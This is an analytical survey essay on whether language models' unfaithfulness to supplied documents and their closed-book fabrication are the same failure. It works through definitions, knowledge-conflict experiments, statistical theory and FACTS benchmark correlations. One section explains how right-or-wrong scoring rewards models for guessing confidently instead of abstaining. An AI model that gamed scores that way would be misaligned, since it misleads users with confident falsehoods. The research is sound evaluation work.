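# Are grounded unfaithfulness and closed-book fabrication the same failure?

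## The two failures, and what it would mean for them to be one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that go beyond the document they were given. Researchers call both hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the original sentence, to summaries with unsupported content and later to almost any fluent falsehood. Whether the word covers one failure or two matters to developers, who need to know whether reducing one also reduces the other. It also matters to readers of public leaderboards, because a single hallucination rate means little unless they know which failure it measures.

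### One fact, asked two ways

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for hallucination, illustrates the difference with the Summer Olympics. One user asks a model where the most recent Games took place, without attaching any document, and the model answers Cape Town, which has never hosted them. Another user pastes in a short text that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where, according to that text, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is factually correct but contradicts the text.

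The Cape Town answer is a closed-book fabrication, meaning that the model had no source, answered from memory and stated a specific false claim as fact. "Memory" here is parametric knowledge, or whatever the model can state from its trained weights alone (the numbers that training adjusts). The Paris answer is grounded unfaithfulness, which is output that contradicts, or is not supported by, a source that the user supplied and told the model to rely on. A source can be a document, a passage or a search result, as long as it is in the model's input.

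Requiring a claim to be "made as fact" excludes abstention, where the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) defend this distinction in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, arguing that expressed doubt gives the reader a cue to check, which a confident error does not. Of the 91 papers they audited with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

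Stale knowledge is another borderline case. A model whose training data stop in September 2023 will name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. Bang and colleagues do not call this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. It is still a false claim from memory, so it counts as closed-book fabrication as defined above. Under their definition, the evaluator has to know what the training data contained, and in practice they use Wikipedia as a stand-in.

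### Support and truth

Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true, and the text about Mars is enough to give an example of every combination.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | The Games took place in 2024 | The Games took place on Mars |
| **Not supported by the text** | The Games took place in Paris | The Games took place in Cape Town |

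Grounded unfaithfulness covers the whole bottom row. A closed-book answer has no text to agree or disagree with, so only the columns apply to it.

People disagree about whether to count the bottom left cell, unsupported but true, as a failure. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article that covers a London mayoral election without mentioning the year. One system's summary correctly added "2016". Their annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, first for support in the article and then for truth. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained something the article did not support, and more than 90% of the material the systems added was false. These models were small by present standards, and a model that knows more should add more truths, so the 90% figure applies to models of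 that period. Unsupported material also appeared in 77% of the journalists' own summaries, mostly because journalists add background. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary, but a hospital that wants a record of what one patient's file contains presumably would not.

The top right cell, a faithful repetition of a false source, is easy to overlook. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, assume that news articles are correct, so in their test set a faithful summary can never count as false. Outside such a test set, sources do contain errors, and a model that repeats one misinforms its reader without committing either failure.

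Qi and colleagues also found that statements that are true but unsupported by the source are hard to detect. They took correct summaries and added descriptions that were not in the article, such as "a city of the United Kingdom" (true) or "a city in America" (false) after "Belfast". They then asked language models to sort 1,336 summaries into unaltered, true addition and false addition. GPT-4o with plain instructions reached an F1 score of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). True additions were the main source of difficulty, which Qi and colleagues attribute to the judging model's own knowledge. This problem could affect other research, because most studies now use a model as judge. If the judge accepts true additions as faithful, knowledgeable models will get better faithfulness scores than they deserve, and the two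 failures will seem more closely linked than they are.

### Three ways to depart from a source

Grounded unfaithfulness takes three forms. The plainest is contradiction, as when a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the summary places it in Rome. The second is unsupported addition, as when a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, which the article never mentions. Both examples come from *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025). In the third, the source does not contain the answer to the question, and the model answers when it should abstain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests for made-up values that the supplied document lacks, and notes that this failure falls outside an existing classification of hallucinations by cause. *DisentQA* (2022) describes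 training a model to abstain when the passage held no answer.

Additions and answers from insufficient sources look more like closed-book fabrication than contradictions do. When a model contradicts a document, the correct answer was in the input, but when it adds a rainforest or fills in a missing value, there is nothing to copy, so the detail has to come from the weights, as it does when there is no document. A question about an insufficient source is close to a closed-book question with unhelpful text in front of it. Maynez and colleagues similarly guessed in 2020 that a summarizer that ignores its source will behave like an open-ended text generator and add things freely, but they did not test their systems without a source.

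There are also different kinds of contradiction. One system in the Maynez study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office, but the system connected them wrongly. By contrast, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, 2026) gave Llama 4 Scout, a model with public weights, altered data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and told it to preserve every value exactly. The model recalled the real date, 1620, and wrote that instead. It is hard to see that as the same fault as inventing a date for a battle it knows nothing about.

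### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Much of the literature sorts hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but researchers don't all define the terms the same way. Maynez and colleagues judge both against the source document. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. Bang and colleagues also judge intrinsic errors against the input, but they judge extrinsic ones against the model's training data.

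| Error | Maynez and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A summary garbles a fact in the document | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| A summary adds a detail the document lacks | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| A model invents a fact with no document supplied | Outside the scheme | Extrinsic |

The middle row is arguable, because Bang and colleagues also describe extrinsic content as something the input can neither support nor refute. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts the HalluLens meaning and classifies this case as the table does. It counts every span marked in RAGTruth as intrinsic. RAGTruth is a collection of answers and summaries in which people marked every span that conflicts with the supplied document or lacks support in it.

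Other papers mix the two meanings. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, judges intrinsic errors against the input and extrinsic ones against "training data or reality". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define both terms relative to a source, but illustrate them with the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, which comes with no source. They classify the answer "Charles Dickens" as intrinsic because it contradicts the "ground truth", although it is extrinsic under the HalluLens definitions.

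So halving "extrinsic hallucinations" may mean fewer embellished summaries in one paper and fewer invented biographies in another. The confusion is worse when the question is whether the two failures are the same. Suppose a study finds that intrinsic and extrinsic errors leave the same trace inside a model. If those terms mean what they do in Maynez and colleagues' work, the study has compared two kinds of grounded unfaithfulness and has not tested closed-book fabrication.

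Liu and colleagues propose to clear this up with a single definition. They point out that any evaluation fixes a reference world *W* (what counts as true), a view *V* (how much of *W* the model can see) and a conflict policy *P* (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). A truth function *T* then labels each claim *c* in the response to an input *x* as true, false or unknown, and the response hallucinates if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim. For a summary, *W* is the article, and for a closed-book question, *W* is the facts of the world, none of which the model can see. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address, it is wrong if *W* is the passage and right if *W* is the world.

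This definition is useful for classifying errors, and it shows that unsupported additions are an awkward case. If the article is silent on a claim, *T* should return "unknown", so the claim isn't a hallucination unless the evaluator has also stipulated that the article is complete. But the definition makes the two failures one by construction, just as "wrong answer" covers both an arithmetic slip and a misread question. Liu and colleagues expect that a model could improve on summarization while getting worse on facts, since the two tests use different reference worlds. The definition doesn't settle whether anything inside the model links the failures, which is an empirical question.

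### How a model writes, and how to set its memory against a source

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the input *x* and the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole response of *T* tokens is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

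In closed-book use *x* holds the question, and in grounded use it holds the source as well. Nothing else in the formula changes, and no step in it checks the output against the source. The model turns the input into probabilities through a stack of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Feed-forward layers transform each position separately, and researchers think they hold much of the stored knowledge. But reading and remembering do not divide cleanly between the two, so we cannot simply attribute "Mars" to attention and "Paris" to the feed-forward layers. Some attention heads mainly serve recall, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory swapped roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

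Researchers alter the source to see which of the two a model follows. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) set out the standard design in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They take a question and a passage containing its answer, then replace every occurrence of the answer in the passage. For example, "Germany" becomes "Taiwan" in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. They keep only questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, then count how often it gives the original answer (*p*ₒ), the substitute (*p*ₛ) or something else. The memorization ratio is *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ). Their T5 models reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75% after training on another. The ratio rose with model size.

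Newer models behave very differently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. They dropped to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the model had given its own answer before being shown the false sentence. When five models were told to use their own knowledge, which makes ignoring the sentence the correct behaviour, their rates fell to between 6% and 71%. Differences in the passages may also explain some of the gap from 2021. After a name is swapped, the rest of the article still describes Germany, which hints at the error, while a lone assertive sentence contains no such hint.

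Kochelka and colleagues also found little resistance. They had nine models turn factual, fictional and counterfactual data into sentences, and the counterfactual versions scored only 0.049 points lower for faithfulness on a five-point scale. With a different model as judge, the drop was 0.177 points. The error about the Battle of White Mountain is therefore real but, at least in this task, rare. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that such comparisons also need matched materials. Some earlier tests compared fictitious documents with an unrelated factual collection, so a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of memory.

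Even well-matched counterfactual passages measure only how often a model overrides its source with what it learned in training. The answer it substitutes is usually true, so a high memorization ratio does not show how often the model invents things. A model with a low ratio may still add claims its source does not support, or answer when the source is insufficient.

### Three tests of sameness

If the two failures are one, models that rarely depart from their sources should also rarely fabricate. This is the easiest test to run, but it is also the easiest to misread because almost everything improves with size. In the Kochelka study, faithfulness rose from 3.49 for the smallest model to 4.96 for one of the largest, and accuracy at telling real Czech and Slovak facts from altered and fictional ones rose from about chance to 54%. Larger models read better and know more, and that alone would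 produce a correlation between the two failures even if they were unrelated. Abstention can just as easily hide a link, because training a model to decline when unsure will reduce its fabrications but may leave its summaries unchanged.

The two failures could be the same in the sense that they share an internal cause. Next-token prediction doesn't count, because it also causes correct answers. To show a shared cause, researchers would have to find a component or signal that, when altered, changes both failures but leaves most other behaviour alone. Even hallucinations of a single kind may not share a cause in this sense. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares errors on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, with errors on NQ-Open, a set of ordinary factual questions. The TruthfulQA errors looked like weak control over misleading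 associations, while in the NQ-Open errors the relevant retrieval systems seemed to be present but failed to work together.

One way to test whether two failures are the same is to see whether they respond to the same changes. Kim and colleagues sort errors this way, without looking inside the model. They ask each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and the settings for picking the next token, but adding no new information. If any version brings out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a "confabulation". The wrong answers alone would not have revealed this division. Existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions, which suggests that the split is real. But where an error falls depends on how many versions are tried. Another paraphrase can reclassify a confabulation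 as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper bound.

These tests can give different results for the same pair of failures. Aspirin lowers a fever whether the cause is influenza or an infected wound, and training a model to abstain could likewise reduce both failures, even if their causes differ, by changing the decision to answer. Two failures might instead share a cause but need different remedies, because the model has a document to reread in one case and not in the other. The result may also depend on which departure from the source a study measures. Answering from an insufficient source could be the same failure as closed-book fabrication, while replacing 2013 with 1620 could be a different one.

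## Theory: what training and scoring predict about each failure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest theoretical case that hallucination is an ordinary statistical error. Part of the argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and the rest concerns the scoring that guides later training. Neither part focuses on the difference between grounded and closed-book answers, so we have to infer from each part's assumptions how far it applies to either kind.

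### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues begin by turning the problem of writing valid text into one of recognizing it. Imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which the theory assumes is free of errors, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. The task, which they call Is-It-Valid, is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the judge: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and invalid otherwise. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

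share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × share of wrong labels − |V|/|E| − δ

A model can mislabel a statement in two ways, and both lead to bad output. It may rate an error too highly. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the statements to be labelled, but the model generates this one with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the labelling error rate. The model may also rate valid statements too low. Suppose 30% of the training text falls below the 1/|E| threshold. A calibrated model also produces below-threshold statements about 30% of the time. Very little of that 30% can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each of those below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

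The term δ is the gap between those two 30% figures, so it measures miscalibration. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. Later training can upset calibration, which is why Kalai and colleagues say errors are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. A database of questions and answers, for example, would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to any question it didn't contain.

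### Facts seen only once

The bound is informative only where validity is hard to judge. Birthdays are the standard example, because no pattern links a name to a date and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and Vempala had already derived a bound for such "arbitrary" facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extends it to cover prompts and abstentions.

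An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to estimate, from the training data alone, how many birthdays a model will have missed. Say the data contain ten birthday statements: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three people with a single obituary. The once-seen rate is 3/10, so the estimated chance that the next such statement concerns someone absent from the data is 30%. The model may well have memorized the three obituaries, but they indicate how many other people are missing. For those missing people, a calibrated model that gives dates as often as its training text does can only pick one at random.

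Ten statements are too few for the theorem itself. With *N* training examples it guarantees, with 99% probability, that

error rate ≥ once-seen rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For 100 million statements, a once-seen rate of 30% and perfect calibration, the corrections are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the model's error rate is at least 28%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model with an error rate of at most about 30%, so the bound is tight.

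*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns varied the share of novel facts in simulated training sets, and that hallucination changed as predicted. The earlier Kalai–Vempala bound can become uninformative for very large training sets, a weakness that *Innovation* (2026) fixes. Under the assumptions in *Innovation*, a model avoids hallucination completely only if it gives no probability to anything beyond the facts it has observed.

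### When the fact is on the page

The general bound still holds when the prompt includes a source. "Valid" then means supported by that source, and the proof is unchanged. The proof of the once-seen theorem, however, assumes that the trained model is independent of the answers to questions absent from training, so those answers can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. This assumption fails when the prompt includes an obituary, because the model can copy the date from it even if the date never appeared in training.

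Errors about facts in the prompt therefore need a different explanation, which Kalai and colleagues give under the heading of poor models. They consider an older kind of program that predicts each word from the previous two, and ask it to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". When it chooses between "her mind" and "his mind", the pronoun is not among the previous two words, so it must be wrong at least half the time. A more modern example is counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. More facts in training would not have helped in either case. The bound therefore covers both failures, but on this account one comes from missing knowledge and the other from poor use of the input, so they do not share a cause.

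The once-seen argument does apply in part to unsupported additions, which come from memory. If an article omits the mayor's birthday and a summary includes one, the argument applies to whether the date is true, but it doesn't predict how often a summarizer will add a birthday.

Other theory that handles supplied context does not fill this gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* defines separate risks for contradicting the input and going beyond it, but then uses standard learning bounds that would apply to any yes-or-no error. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the way a model combines knowledge spread across its parts creates an obstacle that could remain even if learning were perfect. It also examines which claims can be certified once someone supplies outside evidence, but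 an answer would not predict how often a model departs from its source.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be the probability, by the model's own estimate, that its best answer is right. Guessing then scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.

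If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Guess only above** | **0%** | **50%** | **80%** |

A test designer can also choose a confidence threshold *t* and make guessing worthwhile only above it by setting the penalty for a wrong answer to *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold in the question, since nine of the ten they examined give no credit for abstaining.

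The calculation describes the best strategy for a test-taker but doesn't show what training did to any particular model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They contribute indirectly, because developers tune and select models for high scores.

The calculation doesn't depend on where the answer comes from, so it also applies when a source is insufficient. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing when a search turns up nothing useful. A summarizer can also abstain on individual details by leaving out the doubtful ones. But the calculation does little to explain why a model reads "Mars" and writes "Paris", because the answer was available and abstaining would also have been a mistake.

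Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, 2026) tried the penalty of 4 on three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. They loaded each product with 1,000 documents, one per question, but 18 of the documents turned out to lack the answer. Over three runs, CustomGPT.ai's product answered those 18 questions 16.7% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2% and Google's Gemini 98.1%. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were true. Under ordinary scoring, Gemini would get 33 points for answers the documents didn't support. With the penalty for its 20 false answers, its total is 33 − 4 × 20 = −47. Do Rosario and colleagues go further and count all 53 answers as errors, because the products are supposed to answer from the documents.

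Eighteen questions is a small sample, and the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product was the only one of the three with no instruction to decline. Even so, a simple version of the scoring account does not easily explain the spread. Right-or-wrong benchmarks are common across the industry, so they alone cannot be the reason one product nearly always answers and another usually declines.

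### Training summaries that go beyond their articles

An older account attributes unfaithful summaries to the training examples. The systems that Maynez and colleagues tested had learned from about 204,000 BBC articles, each paired with its introductory sentence as the target summary. Training rewards a system for reproducing that sentence word by word, including any background the journalist added that the system cannot find in the article.

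The figures fit this account for additions but not for distortions. At least one addition appeared in 73.1% of the journalists' sentences and in 63.3% to 71.5% of the summaries, depending on the system. Distortions of the article's content appeared in only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries. The system with a built-in mechanism for copying words from the article made the fewest additions and the most distortions. Maynez and colleagues conclude that both the data and the models' shortcomings contribute to unfaithfulness.

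Such data break Kalai and colleagues' assumption that training text is error-free. If validity means support from the article, a model that imitated the journalists perfectly would be perfectly calibrated and still produce unsupported summaries as often as they did. The two accounts also complement each other. The journalists presumably knew the first names and dates they added. The systems learned to add such details without learning the facts, which would explain why their additions were nearly always false.

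Later experiments changed the training data or its labels and tested the effect on output. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) gave a model a label for how noisy each training pair was, which reduced hallucination without reducing how much of the source the output covered. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) rewrote unsupported sentences in a training set of hospital-stay summaries. Models trained on the revised summaries were much more faithful than models trained on the originals or on a set with the bad examples removed. These results are good evidence that mismatched examples cause unfaithful output, at least in models trained for a single task.

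Today's assistants are trained on a far wider mix of data, and the newer version of the account concerns the balance of that mix. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that few examples in three popular training sets depended on text supplied by the user, and suggests that models therefore learn to give such text too little weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues in which training a model on questions it could already answer from memory made it rely more on memory and less on the source. Unlike the older version, this one can account for contradictions.

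### What each account predicts

The three accounts lead to different expectations for the three tests of sameness.

| Account | Do the failures go together across models? | Do they share an internal cause? | Do they respond to the same changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-seen facts | No, apart from the general effect of size | No | No: wider factual coverage mainly reduces fabrication |
| Right-or-wrong scoring | Yes, for fabrication and answers from insufficient sources | Yes, in the choice to answer or abstain | Yes: penalizing errors reduces both |
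| Mismatched training summaries | No | No | No: cleaner summaries reduce only additions |

The "no" in the top row assumes that how accurately a model reads a source doesn't depend on what it already knows, which may be wrong. If models misread unfamiliar names more often than familiar ones, rare facts would make both fabrication and errors about the source more likely, and the two failures would be correlated.

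The scoring account's prediction depends on whether a model uses the same confidence estimate and threshold with and without a source. There is some evidence that it does. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of components in each of ten models, using both questions with no definitive answer and passages that lacked the answer. The prediction also depends on what the grader counts as an error. A penalty for false answers gives a model no reason to withhold a true answer that the source doesn't support, so it could reduce fabrication while leaving much of this unfaithfulness in place.

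The bottom row assumes that the habit of adding details stays within summarization. If training on embellished summaries makes a model more likely to make unsupported claims in general, cleaning up those summaries should also reduce fabrication. Under the newer account, about the balance between memory and source, fixing one failure could worsen the other. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports such a pattern in Qwen3 models. Fine-tuning with more supplied context raised accuracy when the test included a helpful source, but generally lowered it when there was no source or a misleading one. However, accuracy doesn't distinguish fabrications from abstentions, so the drop without a source may not mean that the models invented more.

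## Tests that put the same models through both tasks

Few benchmarks test the same models both with a document and from memory, so few can show whether the two failures correlate across models. The most useful is the FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle launched in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 15 models: six from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, three from Google and two from xAI. Separate tests cover closed-book questions, long answers based on a supplied document, and questions answered with a search tool. A fourth test uses images and has little bearing on the comparison.

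### How FACTS scores each task

The closed-book test has 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' training data. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five strong models with public weights had all failed, which makes error rates much higher than in ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with a further label for cases it cannot decide. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

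The document test reuses the 1,719 prompts from an earlier version that Google DeepMind (2024) released. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that can be answered from the document, and an instruction to use only that document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge the responses. Each judge fails a response if it finds any claim that the prompt does not support, and the score averages their verdicts.

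The judges also count a response as inaccurate if it doesn't do what the user asked, however well supported it is. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. Without this rule, a model could get a high score by giving vague answers. But the rule means that a "grounding failure" in FACTS may be unfaithful or merely unhelpful, and the published scores do not separate the two.

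Answer length also affects the scores. If a model gets 2% of its claims wrong, independently of one another, a response with 10 claims fails 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and one with 30 claims fails 45% of the time. A closed-book answer usually contains a single claim. A wordy model could therefore do badly on the document test without making more errors per claim.

The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, 252 accepted and 68 rejected. The published precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 bad responses and wrongly rejected 42 good ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69.

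### Models that change places

OpenAI's o3 ranks 4th of the 15 models when answering from memory, with 57.1% accuracy, but 14th on the document test, with 36.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks 9th from memory (30.7%) and 2nd with documents (69.9%). The 95% intervals on these scores are only about two points either way, so the choice of test questions does not explain the reversals.

A newer model can also improve at one task and get worse at the other. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book test and 55% fewer on the search test. On the document test, though, its failure rate was 31.0%, about a fifth higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.8%. By March 2026, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the closed-book test with 78.93% and the search test with 85.56%, according to The Aggregate Digest's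 *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

The overall FACTS score hides such differences because it averages all four tests. Claude 4.5 Opus scores 62.1% with documents and 30.6% from memory, nearly the reverse of o3, but their overall scores are close (51.3 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 52.0 for o3).

The choice of judges may have affected some of the document ranking. Language models tend to favour their own output, so Cheng and colleagues use two judges. Even so, the top four models on the document test are the three Gemini models and GPT-5, each of which is either a judge or closely related to one. Favouritism can't explain the whole ranking, since o3 and o4 mini also come from OpenAI and finish last, but it could account for part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's high place.

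### Three closed-book error rates

Accuracy counts fabrications and abstentions alike as misses, but FACTS also publishes each model's hedging rate, its name for abstention, and the remainder is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, which got 76.4% right and abstained on 1.4%, the remainder is 22.2%. (This includes the few responses that the grader could not decide.)

That share can be divided by three different totals. With *C* for correct, *A* for abstained and *W* = 100 − *C* − *A* for wrong, all in percent, the rates are:

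- wrong answers over all questions: *W* / 100
- wrong answers over attempts: *W* / (100 − *A*)
- wrong answers over questions not answered correctly: *W* / (100 − *C*)

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Failed with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 1% | 22% | 23% | 94% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 13% | 31% | 36% | 70% | 30% |
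| o3 | 57% | 2% | 41% | 42% | 96% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 5% | 64% | 68% | 93% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 45% | 35% | 63% | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 16% | 51% | 20% | 42% |

Of all 15 models, GPT-5 mini gives wrong answers to the smallest share of all questions, although it also answers few correctly. It abstains on two thirds of the questions and gets about half of the rest wrong. Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error rate per attempt, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it almost always gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

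A user who wants to know how many false answers to expect needs the share of all questions, and one who has just received an answer needs the share of attempts. Both rates fall as a model learns more facts. The last rate comes closest to measuring how readily a model fabricates when it doesn't know the answer, which is the tendency to compare with grounded unfaithfulness. It is an imperfect measure because it covers only the questions each model missed, and Gemini 3 Pro missed fewer and presumably harder questions than GPT-5 mini did.

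### Do the two scores rise and fall together?

Cheng and colleagues do not publish correlations between their tests. The coefficients below are new calculations from their tables, using the standard formula

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are one model's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. A value of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

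| Document test | Closed-book test | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.33 | −0.22 to 0.72 |
| Failure rate | Wrong, of all questions | 0.45 | −0.08 to 0.78 |
| Failure rate | Wrong, of attempts | 0.45 | −0.09 to 0.78 |
| Failure rate | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 0.11 | −0.43 to 0.59 |

With 15 models, a correlation must reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The two rates that depend heavily on knowledge correlate moderately with document failures, while the rate closest to pure fabrication shows almost no correlation. We would expect this pattern if better models tended to do better at both tasks but a model's tendency to guess had little to do with misusing a document. But the intervals are so wide that the data can't establish that 0.11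 and 0.45 differ.

### Why 15 models settle so little

Removing a single model can change the correlation of 0.45. It drops to 0.26 without o4 mini, which did badly on both tests, and rises to 0.64 without Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often guesses from memory but does well with documents.

Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so the 15 models are not independent cases. All four Claude models, for example, abstain on at least 14% of closed-book questions and rank between 5th and 9th with documents. The usual significance threshold of 0.51 assumes independence, so the real one is probably higher.

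General ability is a harder problem because it could produce the correlation by itself. If it correlates at 0.67 with each score and nothing else connects the two scores, they will correlate at 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45, which is the highest figure in the table. That correlation is therefore compatible with two separate failures that both become rarer as models improve.

Measurement error usually works in the opposite direction and makes a real link look weaker. The standard correction, known as the attenuation formula, is

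r_observed = r_true × √(R_x × R_y)

Here *R* is a test's reliability, the share of the variation between models that reflects real differences. If the document test had a reliability of 0.70 and the closed-book test 0.90, the square root of their product would be 0.79. A true correlation of 0.57 would then be measured as 0.45, and a true correlation of 0.14 as 0.11.

The limited number of questions causes little of this error in FACTS. On the document test, the typical uncertainty is just over one point, compared with a standard deviation of 13 points between models, which gives a reliability of about 0.99. The judges are a more serious concern. If they made the same mistakes at the same rates for every model, the differences between models would shrink but their order wouldn't change, and the correlation would stay almost the same. But the reliability falls if the judges are harsher on one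 model's style than another's, and the published intervals don't reflect this. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so the 0.70 example is only an illustration.

### Older panels with a wider range of models

Comparisons that include both weak and strong models find a closer link between the two failures. Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, tested 20 models, all small by present standards, on 15 tasks. They averaged the results into a faithfulness score, for sticking to the input, and a factuality score, for recalling facts correctly. Both scores rose with size in every series of models they compared. Between the GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, the smallest and largest, faithfulness rose by 2.2 points and factuality by 4.9. Across the 17 models with both scores published, the correlation between the scores works out at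 0.66.

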